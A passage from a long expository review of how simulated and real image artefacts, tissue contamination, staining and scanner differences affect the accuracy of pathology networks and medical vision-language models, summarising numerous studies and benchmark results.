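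A pathologist on the team sorted the patches that the network got wrong under a stronger blur, seven pixels wide. The blur mainly caused errors in patches that were already hard to classify. The missed tumours included patches with a single cancerous gland or less and patches of well-differentiated cancer, which looks much like healthy tissue. The false alarms included inflamed glands, precancerous changes and glands that had shrunk away from their surroundings, a preparation flaw that is common around tumours.

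Under several manipulations, the three scans of the same 51 slides produced up to four times as many false alarms as two of the other datasets. The benign patches in these scans lay right beside tumours and often contained precancerous changes, so the network had given them a higher probability of cancer even before the manipulations. The same artefact can therefore cause more false alarms at a hospital with more borderline tissue, and a drop in performance measured at one hospital may not apply at another.

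### Brightness, contrast and a scanner set by eye

In the lighting experiments, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues changed brightness and contrast in steps of 10%, and even small changes reduced accuracy somewhat. Raising either had an especially strong effect on one dataset. They found that an operator had set the scanner for that dataset by eye, while the other scanners had the manufacturer's calibration.

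Differences between patients cannot explain the gap, because the network did better on the same slides when they were scanned on two other scanners. Those scanners also differed in other ways, so the manual setting is a likely but unproven cause. The dataset's images may already have been near the limit of what the network could handle, and a further change pushed them over it. The network had classified all of these patches correctly before the experiment, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

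The experiment may also overstate the effect of a real lighting fault. The network normally receives images after software has standardised their brightness and stain. The researchers apparently altered the patches after this step, so the software could not correct the change.

To test the effect of stain, the researchers copied nine staining styles, ranging from weak to strong, from real slides onto the patches. They also tested the patches in their original colours. Styles that looked poor to a pathologist caused substantial losses in performance. The network is designed for one reference stain, so the test partly measures the effect of skipping stain standardisation or standardising to the wrong target.

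### What the heat maps add

To see why the errors occurred, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. If a thread caused errors by resembling cancer or healthy tissue, Grad-CAM should have highlighted the thread. It did not highlight threads, dust, fingerprints or squamous cells, so these objects seemed to cause errors by covering useful tissue. When images were blurred, the network relied on roughly the same regions, even after its output had changed from tumour to benign.

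With stretching and stain changes, however, the coloured regions shifted between versions of a patch, which suggests that the network was picking up different features. This could explain why stretching produced the most false alarms of any manipulation. A distorted healthy gland may acquire a shape that the network associates with cancer.

These maps are weak evidence on their own. The published examples show one tumour patch for most flaws and two for stain. Each map divides a patch 150 micrometres wide into 8 by 8 cells, so a cell is about 19 micrometres wide and may contain both a thread and the tissue beside it. The maps also show only which areas influenced the network's output, without identifying the features in those areas that mattered.

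Threads, spots and squamous cells each caused many errors that no other flaw caused. This gives some independent support to the idea that the outcome depended on where the object happened to land.

### Why the scores could only fall

Every dataset started with a perfect F1 score because the researchers had kept only patches that the network classified correctly. This makes the curves easy to compare, but it also means that any change in the score will make the artefact look harmful.

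Testing a network only on images it originally classified correctly can make a change to those images look more harmful than it is. In an invented example, a network classifies 950 of 1,000 patches correctly. When the images are flipped, it gets 10 of those 950 wrong but 10 of the other 50 right, so its accuracy is still 95%. If the researchers had excluded the 50 original errors, accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to 98.9%, because they would miss the 10 improvements.

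The flips and rotations in the real experiment can serve as a rough control for this effect. Flipping a patch hides nothing, yet F1 dropped by up to 0.02. A fingerprint lowered it by about as much. Even the three-pixel blur looks less alarming by this standard, because missing 4.95% of tumour patches gives an F1 of 0.975 at best, close to the lower bound for rotations. Threads and stronger blur clearly did more harm. The mild flaws may have done little more than change how borderline patches were classified.

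The percentages also refer to patches rather than patients. Missing one tumour patch in 20 matters most for a man whose only cancer is a few glands in one patch, and blur made the network miss that kind of patch. On the other hand, the researchers added one flaw to every patch, while a real slide may have several flaws in some places and none in others.

### Folds, pen marks and uneven lighting

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues left out folds because they are difficult to simulate, and pen marks because laboratories usually scan a slide before a pathologist draws on it and can clean off any marks made earlier. However, a program can draw a passable fold. It picks a curved path across the patch, copies a strip of nearby tissue, blurs it slightly and multiplies its brightness values by those underneath. It then repeats the step, because folded tissue has three layers where there was one. If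 one layer lets through 70% of the light, three let through 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which produces the dark band seen in a real fold.

Other flaws are simpler. The program draws a bubble as a pale, partly transparent blob with a dark rim, and a pen mark as a dark stripe that lets some tissue show through. For uneven lighting, it adds three broad, smooth bumps together and uses the sum to vary the brightness across the patch between 80 and 110% of normal.

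These simulated artefacts had a modest effect on a lung cancer classifier. Many lowered its AUC slightly, and folds, pen marks, altered stain and uneven section thickness lowered it the most. Folds, pen marks and altered stain also did the most harm to a network that labels structures in kidney tissue. Uneven lighting did less harm, although the range of brightness was narrow. The lung results are probably too favourable, because the classifier may have been trained on many of the test slides.

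The kidney network's errors extended beyond the damaged area. A tear across part of one patch caused it to relabel a whole region of tubules as glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. The network labelled some folds and pen marks "miscellaneous", a label used in the training images for specks of stain, among other things. This was fairly sensible, and it was possible only because the network had a category for things that are not tissue.

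The size of a flaw is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. The other results are also sharply nonlinear. In the cell images of Kagiyama and colleagues, doubling the blur from 0.4 to 0.8 pixels made UNI's drop in performance about seven times larger, and the prostate network tolerated compression up to a point, after which its performance fell abruptly. Extrapolating in a straight line from two mild levels would not have predicted either result.

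### Foreign tissue on the slide

A pathologist who examines 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three to be contaminated with tissue from another patient or organ, according to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’*. Most of this contamination does no harm because trained pathologists recognise and ignore it.

Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, tested whether slide models can do the same. They trained four models that use attention pooling, the weighted averaging of patches described earlier. Three were trained on placenta slides. One detected decidual arteriopathy, a disease of small arteries linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy, one estimated the length of the pregnancy, and one identified visible lesions such as blood clots. The fourth detected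 cancer in prostate needle biopsies.

To contaminate a slide, the researchers took random patches from a slide of another tissue, such as bladder or bowel, and added their feature vectors to the patient's set. A dose of 10% meant 10 foreign patches for every 100 of the patient's own. The patient's patches stayed unchanged.

Without added tissue, the artery model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding 1% prostate tissue lowered it to 0.69, and adding 10% lowered it almost to chance. Bladder, small bowel and fallopian tube caused false positives, while prostate, blood and umbilical cord caused false negatives.

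In the journal version of *Tissue Contamination Challenges the Credibility of Machine Learning Models* (2024), 10% bladder tissue raised the average error of the model that estimated the length of pregnancy from 1.626 to 2.371 weeks. The abstract of the 2023 preprint agrees, but its text gives almost the same error for 5% bladder tissue. A summary statistic can hide the problem. In the preprint, the average error with 30% bladder tissue was 6.87 weeks, but R², which measures how closely the estimates track the true values, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. All the estimates had shifted downwards together, so their order barely changed.

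Loose blood increased the number of slides that the lesion model wrongly labelled as clots from 4 to about 27 with 20% blood and about 64 with 70%. Balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891 with 20% blood, because the model still recognised the other lesions. Amounts this high are realistic, since laboratories often receive blood with the placenta and it can make up a third of the tissue on a slide.

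Bladder tissue had the largest effect on the prostate model. Among 314 cancer-free cases, the model gave 20 false alarms with no bladder tissue added, about 51 with 10% bladder and about 197 with as much bladder as prostate. The researchers then took the 10 bladder patches that the model weighted most heavily and added only those to each cancer-free case. This caused false alarms in 306 of 316 cases (97%).

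The 97% figure is close to a worst case because the researchers chose the patches for their influence on this particular model. A random scrap of bladder would have less effect. The bladder slide also contained a low-grade tumour, so calling the tissue cancerous is a more understandable mistake than it would be for healthy bladder, although a pathologist would still know that it did not belong in a prostate biopsy. The 10 patches together covered much less than 1 square millimetre, the average size of a contaminant in practice, so the worst case does not require an unusual amount of tissue.

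### How a few patches can outweigh a thousand

Attention pooling explains why such a small amount of tissue can matter. The weight a of each patch comes from a raw score s, which a function called softmax converts as follows:

aᵢ = e^sᵢ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

The exponential exaggerates differences between scores. Suppose a healthy slide has 1,000 patches that each score 0, and 10 foreign patches that each score 3 are added. Each healthy patch contributes e⁰ = 1 to the total, and each foreign patch contributes e³ ≈ 20.1. The foreign patches make up about 1% of the patches but receive 201 ÷ 1,201, or about 17%, of the weight.

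Whether this changes the diagnosis depends on the values the final layer gives the foreign patches. For example, the layer might classify a slide as cancer when the weighted average of the patch values is above zero, and give healthy patches a value of −1. If the foreign patches have a value of +6, the average is 0.83 × (−1) + 0.17 × 6, or about +0.2, and the diagnosis is cancer. If their value is also −1, the diagnosis doesn't change, despite their large weight. This second case may be what Irmakci and colleagues saw with umbilical cord, which received a lot of attention in the pregnancy-length model but caused no errors.

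Foreign patches have less influence on a slide with obvious cancer than on a healthy one, because the patient's own tumour patches also score highly. If 10 of the patient's 1,000 patches show tumour and have a score of 5, they contribute about 1,484 to the total, and the foreign share falls from 17% to 7.5%.

All four models often gave a patch of foreign tissue more weight than a patch of the patient's own. The pregnancy-length model gave an average patch of prostate twice as much weight as an average patch of placenta. Irmakci and colleagues regard this as a failure in itself because it shows that the models had not learned which diseases belong to which tissue. Their training probably gave them little chance to learn this. The prostate model was trained almost entirely on prostate tissue, so ignoring bladder would not have improved its results.

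The experiment used only one slide for each foreign tissue, so another piece of bladder might have given a different result. The smallest dose, 1%, is also more than a stray fragment would amount to on a large section of placenta, though not on a thin needle biopsy. But real contaminants have caused the same kind of error. Irmakci and colleagues cite a breast cancer system that reported a metastasis because of one stray fragment, and a pancreatic cancer system whose only false alarm in 34 slides came from stomach tissue that the needle had picked up on its way.

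### Tests on newer models

The models in these two studies are from an earlier generation. The prostate patch classifier was a single convolutional network trained for one task, and Irmakci and colleagues took their feature vectors from networks trained on everyday photographs. Many newer systems use pathology foundation models, which were trained on far more images of tissue and its flaws.

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared 12 pathology foundation models with two older convolutional networks. They left each network unchanged, trained a simple classifier on top and tested it on patches from four public collections with 11 alterations, including blur, noise, brightness, compression and stain. They summarised each severity curve by its average AUC over L evenly spaced strengths:

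index = (AUC₁ + AUC₂ + … + AUC_L) ÷ L

The foundation models generally did better than the older networks, but the artefacts still affected them substantially. Values were lowest for noise, brightness and compression, at about 0.4 to 0.6. They were 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes and 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zooming. Larger models stopped doing better beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

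An index of 0.4 is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. Ordinary camera noise would not produce an index this low. It happened because, at each strength, the software searched for the version of the flaw that would increase the network's error the most, rather than adding flaws at random. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to typical laboratory conditions. The ranking of flaws also depends on the maximum blur and brightness change the researchers allowed, so it does not prove that lighting matters more than focus.

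The good result for blur seems to conflict with the steep fall that Kagiyama and colleagues measured for UNI. The tasks may explain the difference, because a blurred patch several hundred pixels wide still shows how its glands are arranged, whereas an image of a single cell contains little except fine detail. Kagiyama and colleagues also tested UNI on enlarged images of antibody-stained cells, which are unlike most of its pretraining data. The measures differ too, since F1, unlike AUC, depends on the classification threshold.

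A flat severity curve can also mean that a model makes little use of the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) blurred the images in a set of multiple-choice questions and found that several models kept most of their accuracy even under strong blur. When the image was blank or came from another question, PathGen-LLaVA still got 55% of the answers right on average. Such a model withstands blur because it gets many of its answers from the wording of the question. A severity curve should therefore include a level at which the image contains no useful information, where a model that relies on the image would score at chance.

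Folds have received less attention and are missing from the 11 alterations in the benchmark by Yajnik and colleagues. Folds are difficult to draw, so in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) cut real artefacts out of other slides. They pasted these onto breast cancer images until the artefacts covered 5, 15 or 30% of the picture, then used a network built on the foundation model CONCH v1.5 to outline tumour and supporting tissue. Every version of the network received the same altered images.

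Training with pasted artefacts improved the outlines at 30% coverage, and by more than training with blanked-out areas did. Some of the damage was therefore avoidable and not caused by hidden tissue alone. But the researchers treated folds, bubbles, pen marks, stray tissue and other flaws as one category, so their results do not show how much harm folds alone cause.

Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, found that the unmodified features of pathology foundation models separate blur, dark spots and pen marks from normal tissue, but do so poorly for folds and blood. A classifier that receives only these features may therefore have trouble distinguishing folds from normal tissue.

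Nobody appears to have repeated the contamination experiment with a pathology foundation model. Better features might help, because a network pretrained on many organs can probably distinguish bladder from prostate. But the small attention network on top would still be trained on slides of one organ, so it would have no examples from which to learn that bladder tissue in a prostate biopsy should get a weight of zero.

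## Radiology experiments with simulated artefacts

Radiology researchers can simulate an artefact by altering either the finished image or the raw measurements from which the scanner builds it. Altering the image is quicker, but altering the measurements follows the physics more closely. Many recent experiments test vision-language models. New versions of these models appear every few months, so published scores are often for versions that developers have already replaced.

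### Imitating the physics

To imitate a patient who moves halfway through an MRI scan, a program calculates the spatial frequencies that the scanner would record for the original image and for a slightly rotated copy, then combines some from each and converts them back into an image. The resulting image contains ghosts, as a real scan would. Movement mainly blurs an ordinary X-ray, so averaging several shifted copies imitates it better.

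The simplest way to simulate noise is to add a random number to each pixel. For low-dose CT, a program can start from the photon counts instead. If a detector would receive 10,000 photons at full dose, it would receive about 2,500 at a quarter of the dose, so the program draws a random count around 2,500. It does this for every ray and then reconstructs the image. The noise is strongest along rays that pass through dense bone, where few photons get through, and this gives the noise a streaky texture.

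To simulate metal streaks, the program adds a piece of metal to an ordinary scan, calculates how much of each X-ray beam would pass through it, and distorts the readings behind the metal. Reconstruction then spreads the false readings across the image. In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also simulated sparse-view CT, in which the scanner measures from too few angles, leaving regular stripes in the image.

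Lighting flaws take less computation to simulate. For a bias field, the program multiplies an MRI image by a smoothly varying factor. For scatter, it adds a heavily blurred copy of the X-ray to the original, which lowers the contrast. If 100 units of radiation pass through one tissue and 80 through its neighbour, the difference is 20%. If scatter adds 100 units to both, the readings become 200 and 180, and the difference falls to 10%. Exposure is easier to simulate incorrectly. Underexposed digital X-rays look grainy, so a program that only changes the brightness reproduces exposure errors on old film instead.

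*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 40 simulated flaws for eight kinds of medical image. Twelve of them, such as blur, noise, brightness and rotation, can affect any image. The other 28 are each specific to one kind, such as metal streaks and cupping for CT, bias field and ghosting for MRI, and scatter, exposure and grid lines for X-rays.

### Matching severity with SSIM

To make severity levels comparable across different flaws, Cui and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how alike two images are. Software compares the original image x with the altered image y in small windows and averages the results:

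SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness in a window, and σ² is the variance, a measure of local contrast. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the light and dark areas of the two images coincide. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical images score 1.

*MedFM-Robust* grades simulated flaws in five levels by SSIM score, from 0.90 to 0.98 at level 1 down to 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5, with each level about 0.1 below the last. A binary search finds the strength at which each flaw produces the target level. For example, if the target is level 3 (0.70 to 0.79), and noise strengths of 10 and 40 give scores of 0.93 and 0.60, the program tries 25, then keeps halving the interval until the score falls in the target range. Some flaws never reach level 5, however strong they are.

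Images with the same SSIM can differ in difficulty. If every pixel becomes 20% brighter, each half of the formula gives about 2.4/2.44, so SSIM is still 0.97. Brightness must more than double to lower the score to 0.55, but noise as strong as the local contrast lowers it to about 0.67. Rotation gives a low score because the pixels no longer line up, though a radiologist could turn the image back. A flaw that wipes out 1% of the image lowers SSIM by only about 0.01, even if that area contained the only tumour.

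In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to set the levels instead. The radiologists looked at each flaw at increasing strengths and marked two points, one where the diagnostic features were still intact and one where diagnosis was difficult but still possible. These levels have a clearer clinical meaning, but they depend on three people's judgement.

### A test with weak artefacts

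Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, had models classify images as normal or diseased. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 retinal scans, with disease in half of each set. The retinal scans were made by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina. The researchers added movement, noise, bias field, cropping or rotation to the images, one artefact at a time. They chose the strengths beforehand and did not match them by SSIM. "Weak" artefacts left the images readable, while "strong" ones were meant to make them unreadable.

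They tested five families of model:

| Model | Developer | Version or year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | August 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June and October 2024 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | Meta | 2024 |
| BiomedCLIP | Microsoft | 2023 |
| MedGemma | Google | 2025 |

BiomedCLIP does not write an answer. It picks the category whose description best matches the image.

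Average accuracy on the unaltered images was only 0.645 for MRI, 0.602 for retinal scans and 0.604 for X-rays. Weak artefacts changed it by −3.34%, −9.06% and −10.46%. These are relative changes, and they look modest until one remembers that guessing would score 0.5:

| Images | Accuracy before | Approximate accuracy after | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.645 | 0.62 | 15% |
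| Retinal scans | 0.602 | 0.55 | 53% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.604 | 0.54 | 61% |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the published averages. Refusals complicate them, because Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, which can push a score below 0.5.

The averages also include models whose accuracy on clean images was already too low to fall much. Llama 3.2 classified most images as diseased, and MedGemma classified most as normal. A model that labels every image "diseased" would score 0.5 on both clean and blank images. The main paper's robustness charts therefore show only the three best models for each kind of image.

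BiomedCLIP's result on X-rays is more informative because the model started well above chance. Weak noise cut its accuracy from 0.760 to 0.466, which is no better than guessing. The movement results for X-rays are harder to interpret because the researchers used TorchIO, a software library whose movement function imitates movement in MRI scans. The altered X-rays therefore probably did not look like films of a patient who had moved.

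### When an artefact raises accuracy

Weak cropping raised the accuracy of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on brain MRI from about 0.65 to 0.739, a relative gain of 13.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background, so the tumour, often large and central, filled more of the picture. But with 200 images, the original accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

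A bias field improved GPT-4o's accuracy on brain MRI by 8.9%. The likely reason is that GPT-4o gave a diagnosis more often, with little improvement in how it interpreted the scans. It sometimes refused to give a diagnosis, which counted as an error, and some models answered more questions when the image was altered.

Noise had a different effect on BiomedCLIP. Its accuracy on brain MRI rose from 0.770 to 0.801, while its sensitivity fell from 0.950 to 0.782. With equal numbers of normal and diseased images, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity must have risen from about 0.59 to 0.82. The model missed more tumours and raised fewer false alarms, similar to the effect of raising its decision threshold. Despite its higher accuracy, it would be less useful to a clinic that used it to find tumours.

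The wording of the prompt could affect results more than the artefact. Cheng and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed only a category as the answer, an open question, and a request to reason step by step. On X-rays with simulated movement, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.809 with the category-only prompt and 0.331 with the step-by-step prompt, mainly because it refused to answer more often with the latter. In MedGemma's step-by-step answers, the stated reasoning contradicted the conclusion for 20% of the unaltered X-rays and 43% of those with weak movement.

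### Gemini's fall and the localisation results

In *MedFM-Robust*, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) had the highest accuracy on questions about clean images, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points when the images had simulated flaws. GPT-4o mini (2024) lost about 6 points from 50.0%, and MedGemma lost 3.1. The other two models, LLaVA-Med (2023) and MedGemma 1.5 (2026), lost less than 8 points each.

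The Gemini figure needs caution because the same model lost only 2.5 points in *MedQ-Deg*, which took some of its questions from the same collection. Milder flaws in *MedQ-Deg* could explain part of the gap, since its radiologists discarded images in which a flaw had hidden the answer. But the figures in *MedFM-Robust* are also hard to reconcile. *MedFM-Robust* reports an average loss of around 8 points from the most harmful flaws, motion blur and Gaussian blur. If Gemini, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma lost 36.1, 6 and 3.1 points on average, the mean over all five models would be about 9 even if the other two lost nothing. Either the averages cover different models or conditions, or one of the figures is wrong.

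Cui and colleagues also asked models to draw a box around a structure. They counted an answer as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. General-purpose models scored only 0 to 10%. After additional training, MedGemma scored 65.4% on clean images and 22.3% on altered ones, and MedGemma 1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. A fairly small change in position can make a correct answer wrong under this test, because a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

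The captions' scores on BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a caption shares with a reference text, fell by less than 0.02. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because a caption that changes "effusion" to "no effusion" keeps most of its matching words.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes models less robust, but the localisation results alone cannot establish this, because the fine-tuned models performed a different and stricter task than the models that answered questions. Two networks that outline organs and tumours allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers trained them in several ways for the same task. The overlap score fell by an average of 0.025 with full fine-tuning and 0.048 with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. Most of the difference between the two methods came from one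 network, SAM-Med2D.

### An apparent disagreement over low-rank adaptation

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about low-rank adaptation. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five levels to five kinds of medical image. They used low-rank adaptation to train BiomedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images and called the result RobustMedCLIP.

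On chest X-rays, RobustMedCLIP's accuracy fell from 60.9% on clean images to 50.8% on corrupted ones, while unadapted BiomedCLIP's barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.0%. Despite the larger drop, RobustMedCLIP was still more accurate on corrupted images. The findings of Imam and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues can both be true because the studies used different measures and comparisons. Imam and colleagues measured error on corrupted images relative to a reference model, which favours RobustMedCLIP. Cui and colleagues measured the drop from each model's own clean score, and compared low-rank adaptation with fuller retraining rather than with no training.

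BiomedCLIP is another model whose score held steady because it was already low on clean images. It scored exactly 37.50% on the clean X-rays and averaged the same under four of the seven corruptions, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same label. UniMed-CLIP (2025) showed the same pattern on mammograms, scoring 39.57% on clean images and under every corruption.

Like the pathology models that answered from the wording of a question, radiology models can take the answer from text. *ModaLens* (2026) examines models that receive a radiology report along with the scan. If the report states the finding, damage to the image may not change the model's answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) raises a similar concern about chest X-rays.

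### Brightness, bias field and exposure

RobustMedCLIP's scores show how much the effect of lighting depends on the kind of image:

| Images | Clean | Brightness changed | Contrast changed | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 60.9% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| Retinal scans | 67.7% | 49.9% | 51.2% | 63.5% |
| Mammograms | 60.7% | 60.6% | 59.8% | 60.7% |

Brightness was far more harmful than noise for retinal scans, and the reverse was true for chest X-rays. The mammogram results mean little, because always giving the same answer may score almost the same as RobustMedCLIP. UniMed-CLIP's results suggest that one fixed answer scores 39.57% on this two-way task, in which case the other would score 60.43%.

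Bias fields did little harm in *MedFM-Robust*. On brain MRI, MRI-specific flaws, including bias field and ghosting, lowered the outlining networks' overlap scores by 0.004 to 0.020, while general flaws such as blur and noise lowered them by 0.013 to 0.045. The small effect is plausible because tumour outlines depend on local contrast, which a gradual change in brightness mostly preserves. For questions about images, Cui and colleagues describe the effect of display windowing and X-ray flaws as moderate but give no separate figure for exposure.

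*MedQ-Deg* tested 40 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Changes in brightness and contrast reduced accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 for blur and low resolution, 3.2 for noise, 4.6 for movement and 5.4 for artefacts such as the stripes of sparse-view CT. The researchers suggest that models see few such artefacts in everyday photographs. Model rankings were similar on 2,000 images with real flaws, which supports the comparison between models but does not show that real flaws reduce accuracy by the same amount.

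Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small loss for GPT-5 mini. Sparse-view stripes lowered its accuracy on questions with fixed answers from 79.64% to 78.21%. These percentages fit a set of 280 questions, where the difference would be four answers. Two smaller open models lost more than 11 percentage points.

### X-rays photographed with a phone

In 2020, Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues published CheXphoto, a dataset of chest X-rays photographed with smartphones, along with digital imitations of such photos. They wanted to test systems for clinics where staff send pictures of films through messaging apps. Glare permanently removes detail from these photos where it turns part of the lung pure white.

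In an encouraging early result, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported in *CheXpedition* (2020) that ten leading chest X-ray networks of the time had an average AUC of 0.924 on the original images and 0.916 on photos of them. These AUCs do not rule out a change in the errors at a fixed threshold, and the networks were specialised classifiers, not chatbots. The flaws that Cheng, Imam and Cui and their colleagues list do not include photographed X-rays, so their experiments do not show how a chatbot would handle a phone photo with a reflection across it.

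### Recognising an unreadable image

The safest response to an unreadable image is to decline to diagnose it and explain why. When artefacts were strong, the models Cheng and colleagues tested flagged poor quality in an average of only 19.4% of replies for MRI, 12.8% for retinal scans and 11.5% for X-rays. Most other replies were silent failures or refusals for other reasons.

The averages hide large differences. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI images with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong movement. GPT-4o flagged only 23% of the images with strong movement. Claude flagged none of the strongly rotated images, but this is less worrying because rotation leaves most of an image's content intact, and these images were probably still readable. Counting them as missed warnings makes the averages look worse.

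Prompts had a strong effect here too. When the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to give only a category, it flagged 5.1% of MRI images with strong noise. With an open question it flagged 62.9%, although the paper gives the same figure for strong movement, so one of the two may be a mistake. A prompt that permits only "normal" or "diseased" leaves little room for a warning, and a hospital that uses one to keep output tidy could suppress warnings without meaning to.

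Models from 2026 still have trouble judging image quality when asked directly. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 2,600 questions about blur, noise and other flaws, and a later revision added newer models. The images included MRI, CT and tissue slides but no ordinary X-rays.

| Respondent | Correct answers |
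|---|---|
| Human experts | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 63.0% |
| Non-experts | 62.5% |
| Random guessing | 37.9% |

The 2026 models did no better than GPT-5, so newer releases had not steadily improved on this task. The table does not include the leading models of late 2026.

A model may also recognise a flaw without acting on it. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) took brain scans from patients with one of two kinds of tumour and removed every slice in which specialists had marked tumour or swelling. They then gave the remaining slices to four models, including GPT-5.4. The models could answer "unsure", but in the worst case a model still named one of the two tumours for 76.1% of patients.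 *MedObvious* (2026) tested whether models notice an image of the wrong body part or from the wrong kind of scanner, and found their overall accuracy far too low to screen out invalid input.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable warning sign. *MedQ-Deg* measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistently the model answered. As image quality fell, accuracy dropped faster than consistency in every model, so a clinician who repeated a question would often get the same wrong answer.

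Mild flaws are the hardest to notice. In the test of quality judgement by Liu, Wei and colleagues, average accuracy was 72% for images without flaws, 67% for images with severe flaws and 56% for images with mild ones. Mild flaws are also more likely to reach a model, since staff can usually see that a badly spoiled scan needs repeating.

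## Staining and scanner differences in pathology models

The formula used to simulate a flaw limits how realistic it is. A new scanner or staining recipe can change colour, sharpness and compression at once, so researchers also test pathology models on slides from different equipment. Some rescan or restain the same tissue, and others compare slides from different hospitals.

### The same tissue or different hospitals

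Scanning one glass slide on two machines produces a pure acquisition shift, so only the scanning can explain a difference in a model's output.

Stain comparisons are less controlled than scanner comparisons, because laboratories usually apply each stain to a fresh section. The public PLISM dataset contains sections of 46 human tissue types, stained with 13 versions of H and E and scanned on seven machines, which makes 91 whole-slide images. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), patches that differ only in scanner show the same physical section, while patches that differ in stain show neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

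*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Caris Life Sciences, compared how well seven pathology foundation models could match a patch to its counterpart in another version of the slide. With Virchow2, a model trained on 3.1 million slides, the counterpart was among the ten closest matches 61% of the time when the scanner differed and 31% when the stain differed. All seven models did worse when the stain changed, but the stain comparison also involved different cells, which may account for some of the gap.

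A drop in accuracy at a new hospital shows that a model transfers poorly, but not why, because hospitals differ in many ways. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) used 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals, one in Valencia that scanned its slides on a Roche machine and one in Granada that used a Philips. If a model did worse on the Granada slides, the scanner, the stain or the patients could be responsible.

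A comparison between hospitals includes differences that rescanning leaves out, such as those in fixation and section thickness. It is also closer to what happens when a hospital buys a system trained elsewhere.

### One set of slides on five scanners

An early result suggested that a change of scanner could greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested networks that find dividing cells in breast cancer, using 200 tumours and four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner. A statistical measure of how much the images differed did not reflect this loss.

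Pathology foundation models are trained on far more slides than those networks, so they might be expected to cope better. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these models and one older network trained on everyday photographs. They used 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each from a different patient, and scanned every slide on five machines. The machines were two different Grundium models, one Philips, and two units of the same Hamamatsu model, which served as a control.

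The researchers averaged the feature vectors of each slide's patches, then matched each slide from one scanner to the most similar of the 384 slides from another. A model unaffected by the scanner would always match a slide to itself. Between one Grundium scanner and the Philips, CONCH v1.5 did so 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, every model was almost always right, so rescanning a slide changes little by itself.

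Next, the researchers trained small attention-pooling networks on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection from US-led cancer research. The networks predicted tumour grade and the status of three proteins that guide breast cancer treatment: ER, PR and HER2. The AUC was mostly similar across the five scanners. The main exception was grade, where most models did worse on the Grundium scanner that scans at half the magnification of the others.

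The answers for individual patients were less stable. The researchers measured agreement between the five scans with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

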